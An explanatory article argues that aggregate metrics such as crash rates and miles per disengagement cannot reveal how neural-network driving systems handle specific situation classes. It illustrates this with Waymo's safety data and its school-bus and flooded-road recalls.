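# Why overall driving statistics do not predict how neural-network driving systems handle particular traffic situations

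## What do driving statistics measure, and what are they asked to predict?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs one in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and other American cities. Regulators, insurers and passengers mostly judge such systems by aggregate metrics, which sum or average performance over all the driving done. Examples are total miles driven, crashes per million miles, and how often a human had to take over. An ADS can do very well on all of these and still get one kind of situation wrong most of the time, if that situation is rare or mistakes in it seldom lead to a crash.

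### From sensors to steering

Driving software has four jobs. Suppose a school bus has stopped ahead with its red lights flashing. Perception turns measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the scene, which here includes a stationary bus 40 metres away with its lights on. Prediction estimates what everything in the scene will do next, including the child who may step out from in front of the bus. Planning picks a path and a speed, which here means stopping well short of the bus. Control then works the brakes and the steering.

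Engineers can split these jobs among separate modules or give them all to one program. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs. Its modular example is Stanley, a car with about thirty modules in six layers that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. When a modular car makes a driving error, an engineer can check what each module passed to the next and find the first wrong output, such as a missed obstacle. In the end-to-end design, a single deep neural network (DNN) turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. It has so few intermediate outputs that it is very hard to work out why it made a mistake. Modular cars also use DNNs, especially for perception.

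A DNN is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to training data, so the usual way of checking software does not work on it. In a conventional program, a programmer writes a rule for school buses, and an inspector can find that rule and work out what happens if one of the bus's lights is broken. The source code of a DNN contains no such rule. It specifies how many artificial neurons there are, how they connect and how training adjusts the weights. The same code with different weights drives differently. An inspector can read the weights, but they are a very long list of numbers with no entry for school buses.

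In *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, a 2020 article from the German Aerospace Center, Utesch, Brandies and colleagues point out that a trained network is deterministic, so identical input produces an identical decision. But real sensor input is noisy and never repeats exactly, and the network may process two scenes very differently even if they look the same to a person. The car may therefore stop for one bus and not for the next, for no visible reason. Researchers have tools that generate inputs likely to cause errors, or that highlight which parts of an image influenced a decision. Utesch and colleagues judged in 2020 that these tools either added to the list of cases with a known outcome or explained single decisions, and that neither kind predicted how a network would handle a whole type of situation.

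That leaves watching the system drive, and the simplest way to summarise a lot of watching is to count.

### The usual metrics

Distance driven is the most basic count. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026. Distance alone measures only experience. Dividing the number of crashes by distance gives a crash rate. Over those miles, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. The human reference rate, which is the estimated crash rate of human drivers with which analysts compare an ADS, was 3.77 per million miles.

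Unlike the other statistics, distance per disengagement depends partly on a person. A disengagement occurs when automated driving is switched off, often because a supervising human takes over. California has required companies that test on its roads to report disengagements every year since 2014. The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles up to the end of November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, calculates 646 miles per disengagement for Nuro, 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox.

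The California DMV warns that its reports are not meant for comparing companies, although the figures, taken at face value, make Zoox's system about three times as good as Waymo's. Zoox's figure rests on 20 disengagements. The companies do not test on the same streets, and the reports leave out all driving under a deployment permit, the stage after testing. The old rules also made companies report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*), so a nervous test driver could lower a company's figure without any change in the software. The state updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026), and companies now report takeovers that follow a real malfunction.

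The individual disengagement reports do describe where and under what conditions each takeover happened. Miles per disengagement throws that part away.

Researchers also use mean scores on benchmarks, which are fixed test suites. A common one for perception is average precision, which rises when a detector finds the labelled objects in a set of test scenes and falls when it raises false alarms. Tampuu and colleagues note that a detector trained to maximise this score treats all objects and locations alike, although nearby moving objects matter most to a driver. Missing a parked car at the far end of the street lowers the score as much as missing a child at the kerb. For networks that steer, the equivalent is the mean squared error between the steering angles chosen by the network and by a human. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*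 (2021), call that error only indirectly related to the quality of driving. They also consider miles driven and frequency of intervention, the two metrics that developers used most, "insufficient to demonstrate the safety" of a vehicle because neither shows in detail how it drives.

### What a fine-grained picture would contain

The school bus is a convenient case for fixing the terms. The numbers in the table are invented.

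| Term | Meaning | The school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Situation class | A set of traffic situations that call for the same kind of response | Every stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, whatever the street, the weather or the model of bus |
| Encounter | One occasion on which the vehicle meets a member of the class | One car comes up behind one such bus on a Tuesday morning |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle meets the class, per mile or per hour | One bus every 5,000 miles |
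| Conditional failure rate | The share of encounters in which the system responds wrongly | The car drives past 3 buses out of 60, or 5% |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer designed the system | City streets up to 45 mph, day and night, no snow |

Situations belong to the same class when they call for the same response, and the objects in them are a poor guide to that response. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street, a child may be running after it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, sudden braking may get the car hit from behind, and running over the ball may be the smaller risk. The same ball can therefore appear in two classes. Conversely, a full-length yellow bus in sunshine and a short one half hidden by a lorry in the rain belong to a single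 class, although their images have little in common.

Deciding which cases count as the same situation is partly a matter of judgement. A school bus with amber lights on, about to stop, calls for a slightly different response from one with red lights on. Whether a car on the far side of a divided road has to stop for the bus depends on the state. A conditional failure rate depends on which of these cases are included.

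Exposure depends mostly on where and when the fleet operates. Robotaxis that carry people home from bars at night meet hardly any school buses. If they worked the morning commute instead, they would meet many more, even with the same software. The operational design domain (ODD) sets only the outer limit on exposure. For example, a system that never drives on snow never meets snowploughs at work. But an ODD such as "city streets up to 45 mph" includes an enormous number of situation classes, and defining it does not mean that anyone has checked how the system handles them.

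A conditional failure rate also counts wrong responses whether or not they do damage. If a car passes a school bus with flashing lights while no child is crossing, that counts as a failure, but overall driving statistics record only distance driven without a crash.

Research on human drivers has a similar measure, called reaction accuracy. A driver who obeys four traffic signs out of five scores 0.8, which is equivalent to a conditional failure rate of 20%. Jahangirova and colleagues reviewed that literature for measures of driving quality and found reaction accuracy in only four papers for traffic signs and two for lane changes, while ninety papers measured how much a car wandered within its lane. This may be partly because a lane-position sensor runs all the time, whereas reaction accuracy requires somebody to record every occasion that called for a reaction, including the uneventful ones.

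### Two questions that sound alike

With these terms it is possible to write down what a crash rate estimates. Set aside harm that other drivers cause, and number the situation classes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then

harm per mile = Σ eᵢ × fᵢ × hᵢ

where eᵢ is the exposure to class *i*, fᵢ the conditional failure rate in that class and hᵢ the average harm that one failure does.

We can forecast how much harm this fleet will do over its next million miles without knowing how much each traffic situation contributes to the total. Dividing the harm so far by the miles so far gives a fair forecast of the harm per mile, provided the fleet keeps running the same software on the same streets at the same hours. The error shrinks as the miles accumulate. An insurer who sets next year's premium from last year's claims reasons in the same way.

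A school district may want to know what the car will do when it meets a stopped school bus, and a fire chief may want to know what it will do when a fire engine is parked across the road. Each question is about a single fᵢ, which cannot be worked out from the sum because one equation with thousands of unknowns has many solutions. A rare class also contributes so little to the total that its failure rate could double without a visible change. The district and the fire chief need to know what happens once the car encounters the bus or the engine, so a low average over miles that contain neither is of little use to them.

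The two questions are harder to separate than this suggests, because "the same driving" is a strict condition. When a company opens in a new city, starts driving on freeways or extends its hours, every weight eᵢ in the sum changes. The old total used the old weights, so calculating a new one requires the individual failure rates fᵢ. Forecasting overall harm under changed conditions therefore requires answering the second question as well. A software update similarly changes the fᵢ.

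Waymo describes its crash figures as "retrospective validation", not as a forecast. It says it judges readiness by its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The case against counting kilometres

In 2020, Utesch and colleagues made this argument by asking what an authority would need to know before approving a DNN to drive. They started from the premise that driven kilometres are not all equal, because distance without an incident represents only the situations encountered. If a company did all its driving on private property, or in one city or country, its record is valid only there.

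Total kilometres also do not reflect the risk that the car encountered. Driving in an area known to be high-risk is stronger evidence of ability than driving the same distance on safe roads, but both add the same amount to the total. One suggested remedy is to publish the situations along with the distance, such as how many intersections the car crossed and how much of the route it shared with cyclists. By one estimate, proving safety would take about 6.62 billion kilometres, and the count usually has to start again when the developer makes more than a minor change to the system.

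In their view, approval instead requires evidence that an ADS reacts to the "semantic class" of a situation, regardless of the particular objects and people in it. For the school bus, this means showing that the car stops for stopped school buses in general. A list of the buses it has stopped for so far would not be enough.

Nobody asks human drivers to prove that they can handle each particular traffic situation. Utesch and colleagues explain that a learner passes the German test after about 30 hours of training, but also has 16 to 21 years of experience getting around in the world, much of it as a pedestrian or cyclist, and can generalise from a few key situations. An examiner who has watched somebody drive well for an hour can therefore reasonably assume that the same person will know what to do about a bus full of children. People probably find a good overall record appealing largely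 because they apply the same assumption to machines.

Utesch and colleagues argue that kilometres in unfiltered natural traffic are more valuable than kilometres in selected scenarios, but a few lines later they argue that kilometres in high-risk places are more informative than kilometres on safe roads. These two standards are in some tension. Each suits one of the two questions above, though the article does not draw that distinction. Natural traffic has the right mix for estimating total harm, while high-risk places supply more encounters of the kind that reveal what the system can do. Utesch and colleagues also keep an aggregate metric, since one milestone they propose is a system that makes significantly fewer errors than an average human driver.

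The paper is also conceptual. It reports no experiments and states that they are still needed to find out whether its four proposed test methods are useful. The point about kilometres doesn't need experiments because it follows from how sampling works, but they are needed to support the more ambitious claim that tests of behaviour can show how a DNN will handle a class of situations it has not yet encountered.

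## What does a good overall crash record establish?

Most robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about how many miles their cars drive without a human driver. Waymo publishes both its mileage and its crashes, so its record is the strongest case for judging an ADS by its totals. Its latest figures cover September 2020 to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

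| Outcome | Waymo, per million rider-only miles | Human reference rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The serious-injury figure is the most impressive, but it rests on only about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

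The percentages depend on the local human drivers as well as on the cars. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human reference rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo knows exactly when and where its cars drove. "For humans, it's not as easy," Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026).

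Waymo calculates a human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would roughly halve the human rate. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. The fair comparison is one per 100 because Waymo's mileage includes only its own cars.

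People crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles that it drove there. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the state mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a robotaxi fleet that operates late at night may face more risk than the human drivers it is compared with.

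The last step, a correction for unreported crashes, applies only to the any-injury rate. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so every 68 reported crashes represent about 100 actual ones. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to roughly 2.6, but Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

### Do other analyses agree?

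Waymo's own researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, analysed 56.7 million rider-only miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, their results included 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The current figures, which cover nearly five times as many miles, show 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians.

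The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that operators must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports include scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, so the researchers read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not.

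The study started with 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded those on private property, those under manual control and those that were not really crashes, which left 736. Only 159 of these would or might have been reported to the police, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

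In San Francisco, however, the IIHS reduction was 35%, compared with Waymo's 90%. The two figures measure different things. The IIHS included crashes that damaged only property, and Waymo (2025) notes in its data release that California's police files miss many of those, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues give San Francisco figures of 0.31 for Waymo and 1.27 for people, a reduction of about 76%. They also averaged over the whole urban area, without weighting for the streets where Waymo drives or correcting for unreported crashes. The size of the reduction therefore depends a good deal on how analysts calculate the human crash rate, although both methods give a large reduction for injuries.

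Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. Waymo cites two studies led by the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily-injury claims. Over 25 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily-injury claims 92% less frequent. Because newer cars have better safety equipment, the larger study also included a comparison with human drivers of recent models, where the reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

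### Objections to the comparison

A robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect of empty cars on injury rates across all companies that file with NHTSA. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes he compared and 66% of the human-driven ones. Among occupied robotaxis the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Empty cars make the average Waymo crash look milder, but they cannot explain why there are so few crashes violent enough to set off an airbag.

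Another objection is that the average human is a low bar, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison as legitimate but warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a system "safe". Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on today's traffic, including drunk drivers, and nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also says public data do not allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hail drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) attempts a rougher comparison of this kind for San Francisco, using mileage that companies had filed with the state. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Driverless cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, crashed more often per mile than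 Waymo's.

The crash record also depends partly on the companies themselves. Waymo supplies its own mileage figures, and each operator writes the accounts of its own crashes. Jang had a large language model classify these accounts and checked the results against the points of contact, which operators enter in separate fields. The contact points indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classification matched in only 7 of them. The IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of written account, though they may well have read it better than the model did.

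Even with these caveats, Waymo's cars very probably crash much less often than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Only several large errors in the same direction could erase the difference between 0.67 and 3.77, and the airbag and insurance figures do not share all the weaknesses of the injury figures.

### One average and many crash types

Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes is 82%, but the reduction can be larger or smaller for particular types of crash. Waymo also breaks the total down by type, and the table gives most of the types. The middle columns show how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over 271.3 million miles and how many Waymo had.

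| Crash type | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersection crashes account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Without them, the overall reduction would be about 73%. Front-to-rear crashes make up a sixth of the total for human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's.

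Even the front-to-rear figure is an average of two very different results. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. A car that brakes hard for no good reason can be partly to blame for being hit from behind, but a table of crash types puts that crash in the same category as one where the car stopped correctly at a red light.

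A crash type describes the collision, whereas a situation class describes what the car had to respond to. Suppose one robotaxi stops properly for a fire engine, another brakes for a plastic bag and a third freezes because it cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals. If another vehicle hits each of them from behind, all three crashes count as the same type. Conversely, a car that misreads a set of broken traffic lights might hit a cyclist, a lorry or a lamp post, so the same mistake could appear under three types.

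The table also leaves out every encounter that ended without a crash, whether the car handled it well or badly, so it can't be used to calculate how often the car fails in a particular kind of situation. Some crashes are missing too. If a Waymo car causes two other vehicles to collide but nothing touches it, Waymo leaves the crash out, because police databases don't list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison with human drivers fair, but it removes evidence about how the Waymo car behaved.

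The same trade-off affects minor crashes. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed nobody's speed by as much as 1 mph. Records of such collisions are poor for human drivers, so Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments. Since June 2025, NHTSA has also required reports of minor damage mainly when the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck the other one. No data on human drivers follow that rule, and Waymo has stopped publishing its comparison for property damage. This makes it harder to learn how a car behaves. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) explains that minor events are far more common than serious ones, so it takes fewer miles to learn from them.

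Dividing crashes into finer categories soon leaves too few for a precise comparison. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists is 19% above the human rate, in contrast to the 86% reduction in the table. That estimate is based on 3 crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

### Weaker statistics

A crash count is nearly useless without the distance driven. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it had also put many more cars on the road, according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Of the 186 crashes it had reported there so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped.

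For most other companies, only crash counts are available. IIHS, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), notes that operators must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Jang avoids this problem by comparing only the types of crashes. Across all companies' driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on the definitions. This is consistent with Waymo's low figure for intersections, but it cannot show whether any of these companies' cars crash more or less often than people do.

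Disengagement reports are useful because, unlike crash records, they can include mistakes that did no harm. California's current rules, which require companies to report takeovers that follow a malfunction, should make these reports more informative than the old ones. But once the operator takes over, no one can see what the car would have done next, so Schwall and colleagues used simulation to estimate it. For 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with trained operators on board, they counted both the real collisions and those that a simulator predicted would have happened if the operator had not stepped in. The Waymo car ran into the vehicle in front in only one of these collisions, a simulated one in which another driver had cut in and immediately braked. This is much better evidence than miles per disengagement, provided that the simulated road users react as real ones would.

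Tesla publishes the distance its customers drive between crashes with its driver-assistance software switched on, next to a much shorter distance for American drivers in general. The person at the wheel has to watch the road and correct the software, so the figure describes the person and the software together. A good result could mean that the software rarely makes mistakes or that people usually catch them. IIHS warns, however, that monitoring such systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. The comparison with all driving will also make the software look safer than it is if customers mostly use it on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities.

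Miles between crashes is also an awkward unit, because the same gain in miles can mean different reductions in crashes. Waymo quotes an example from a checklist for such studies. Suppose one system averages 1 million miles per crash where humans average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where humans average 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes over the same distance and the second has 50% fewer.

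### What can be predicted from the record

If Waymo keeps running similar software on similar streets, its next 100 million miles should bring about 67 injury crashes, though by chance anything from about 50 to 85 would be unsurprising. Human drivers would have about 377 over the same distance. An insurer or a city's transport department can plan with these estimates, which are much better than those available a few years ago. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles, or about 3 crashes. Today's rate of 0.67 does not indicate that the cars have got worse, because three crashes are too few to rule out luck and Waymo has since widened its definition of an injury crash to include injuries of unknown severity.

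The overall reductions have also been steady. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes over 220 million miles, almost the same as the September figures. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said that consistency across locations supports the conclusions. Consistency over time is weaker evidence than it seems, because about four-fifths of the miles in the September edition were already in the June one. Atlanta is a better test, since the cars had no earlier record there. Over its first 8.6 million miles in the city, Waymo had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, against a human rate of 6.44. The good average did carry over to a new city, but again without passengers riding in snow or at freeway speeds.

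It is harder to say what counts as "similar". Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Waymo also pools the miles of many software releases, because each release alone would have too few crashes. And a crash record covers only the hours when a fleet operates, so it can't show how the cars would drive at other times. Tesla recently extended its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. When someone asked why it could not run later, Elon Musk said the company was "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", the Los Angeles Times reported.

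Waymo argues from its overall crash rate to particular situations. It says that over millions of miles a week, its cars regularly encounter other cars running red lights and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, and that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled many such situations badly. This is right for situations that are both common and dangerous because, as the sum in the previous section shows, no single class of situation can contribute more harm than the total. Suppose a car meets some situation every ten miles and one in ten of its mistakes there injures somebody. If the car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles overall, it can get that situation wrong at most about once in 15,000 encounters.

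The same reasoning establishes almost nothing about school buses. Suppose a car meets one every 5,000 miles and one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. A fleet that illegally passed every bus would then injure about five children in 271 million miles, fewer than the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's table. The record is therefore compatible with both perfect behaviour and complete failure around school buses, and Waymo has had to recall its software over how it handled them.

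## In which situations have cars with good overall records failed?

Waymo's cars hurt nobody when they drove past stopped school buses, so the problem came to light through a television report rather than crash statistics. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car pulled out of a side street in Atlanta where a school bus was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out on the left. Its crossing arm, a bar that keeps children far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them, was out at the front. The car stopped but then, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), steered around the front of the bus, past the crossing arm and near the children, and drove off along the other side past the stop arm.

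NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with this single incident on file. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by then and was adding about 2 million a week. NHTSA inferred from this mileage that the fleet had probably done the same thing before, although companies usually cite such figures as grounds for confidence.

Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children (ConsumerAffairs, *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*). That might explain one unusual approach from a side street, but a letter of 20 November from the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was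 still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when school buses run. Waymo refused, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*.

### A fault that arrived with an update

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo describes the defect, explains the cause. Waymo's system has features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including public and school buses, which is normally the right thing to do. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting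 for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The priority-vehicle features were older than this release and had not caused the behaviour before, so the more than 100 million miles of earlier driving could not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm extended. The phrase suggests that Waymo tracks such a rate and that the rate was above zero before the August release. The corrected software reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

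### Violations after the fix

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had improved performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025)). The Austin district disagreed, pointing out that five of the 19 violations it reported came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said the updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the software until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet, which weakens the district's complaint.

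Later violations are harder to excuse. The district's total had reached 24 illegal passes of school buses by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and federal investigators took up another Austin case from 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026)).

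The best account of a single violation comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct an event on 12 January 2026, and the findings are preliminary. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus had stopped on an undivided road in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

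The Waymo car sent a question to a human remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for an answer, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo car did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

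This mistake had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. In the autumn, the software itself had wrongly decided to move, whereas in January the car stopped and sent an appropriate query to a remote worker, who answered it incorrectly. The November update could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this. A child crossing the road faces the same danger in either case, so a conditional failure rate for school buses has to count errors by remote staff as well as by the software. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use such staff.

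On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed. NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

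NHTSA's statement does not fit the schools' published numbers. Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and only five more by mid-January, so most of its cases came before the fix was complete or within three days of it. NHTSA had ordered Waymo to list similar incidents by 20 January 2026 (NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025)), so the agency's count probably includes incidents from Waymo's records that no school district reported. According to an unsigned blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the filing marks the total as confidential and itemises only eight Austin citations, so the public can't check this.

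### How often does Waymo get school buses wrong?

Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out how often Waymo's cars fail to stop for a school bus when they are required to. School districts publish violations, and Waymo talks about citations and collisions. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, but it has not published how many occur in each city or how many required the car to stop.

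At Austin's figure of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars there failed at 5% of stopped buses if they met 30 a week, 0.5% if they met 300, and 0.05% if they met 3,000. The published evidence is compatible with both 5% and 0.05%, and a parent might reasonably react very differently to those two rates.

Dividing Austin's violations by the national number of encounters would be misleading. Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and these cameras recorded the incidents (Education Week, 2026). A city without cameras could have just as many violations and no record of them, so Austin's high count may be due as much to the cameras on its buses as to how the cars drove.

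Waymo's statement about citations is still useful evidence. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, Waymo received 12 citations connected with the software fault, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November 2026. Receiving none would be a marked improvement, provided that Waymo still drives near the same buses at the same hours and the police still issue citations as readily. But the police issue a citation only when a violation is recorded and they decide to act on it, so there will always be fewer citations than wrong responses.

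If the violations really did stop in March, NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the November fix limits how much the fix can have achieved by itself. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about fifteen school weeks between the rollout and late March, so the weekly number of incidents fell by less than half. The failure rate per encounter may have fallen further if Waymo had more cars on the road after the rollout.

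The claim to be better than human drivers has the same gap. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, so the company has some estimate, but the recall report does not give it. The claim may well be true. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people. But a system can illegally pass school buses less often than people do and still do it often enough to worry a school district.

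In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, automated-vehicle safety researcher Koopman asks when a company should stop operating after documents prove that its cars are breaking a traffic law. A crash rate cannot answer that question. Koopman adds that Waymo had options short of a halt, such as putting safety drivers in the cars. Waymo chose to keep driving while it worked on the software. Whether that was reasonable depends largely on the number of encounters with school buses.

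### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water. Four days after the incident, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, covering both generations of its system then in use.

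The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, but the report describes only one event. Some streets flood only a few times a year, and Waymo began in places such as Phoenix, where flooding is even rarer, so a fleet can drive for a long time and provide little data on floods. As far as the report explains, this fault did not depend on a recent release, unlike the school bus fault.

Waymo's first remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It did not change how the cars respond to deep water, so in the sum for harm per mile it lowers the exposure eᵢ and leaves the failure rate fᵢ unchanged. The precaution is sensible and can work well if forecasts and maps are good, but a subsequent year without a flooded car would provide very little evidence about what a car does when it reaches the water.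 Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

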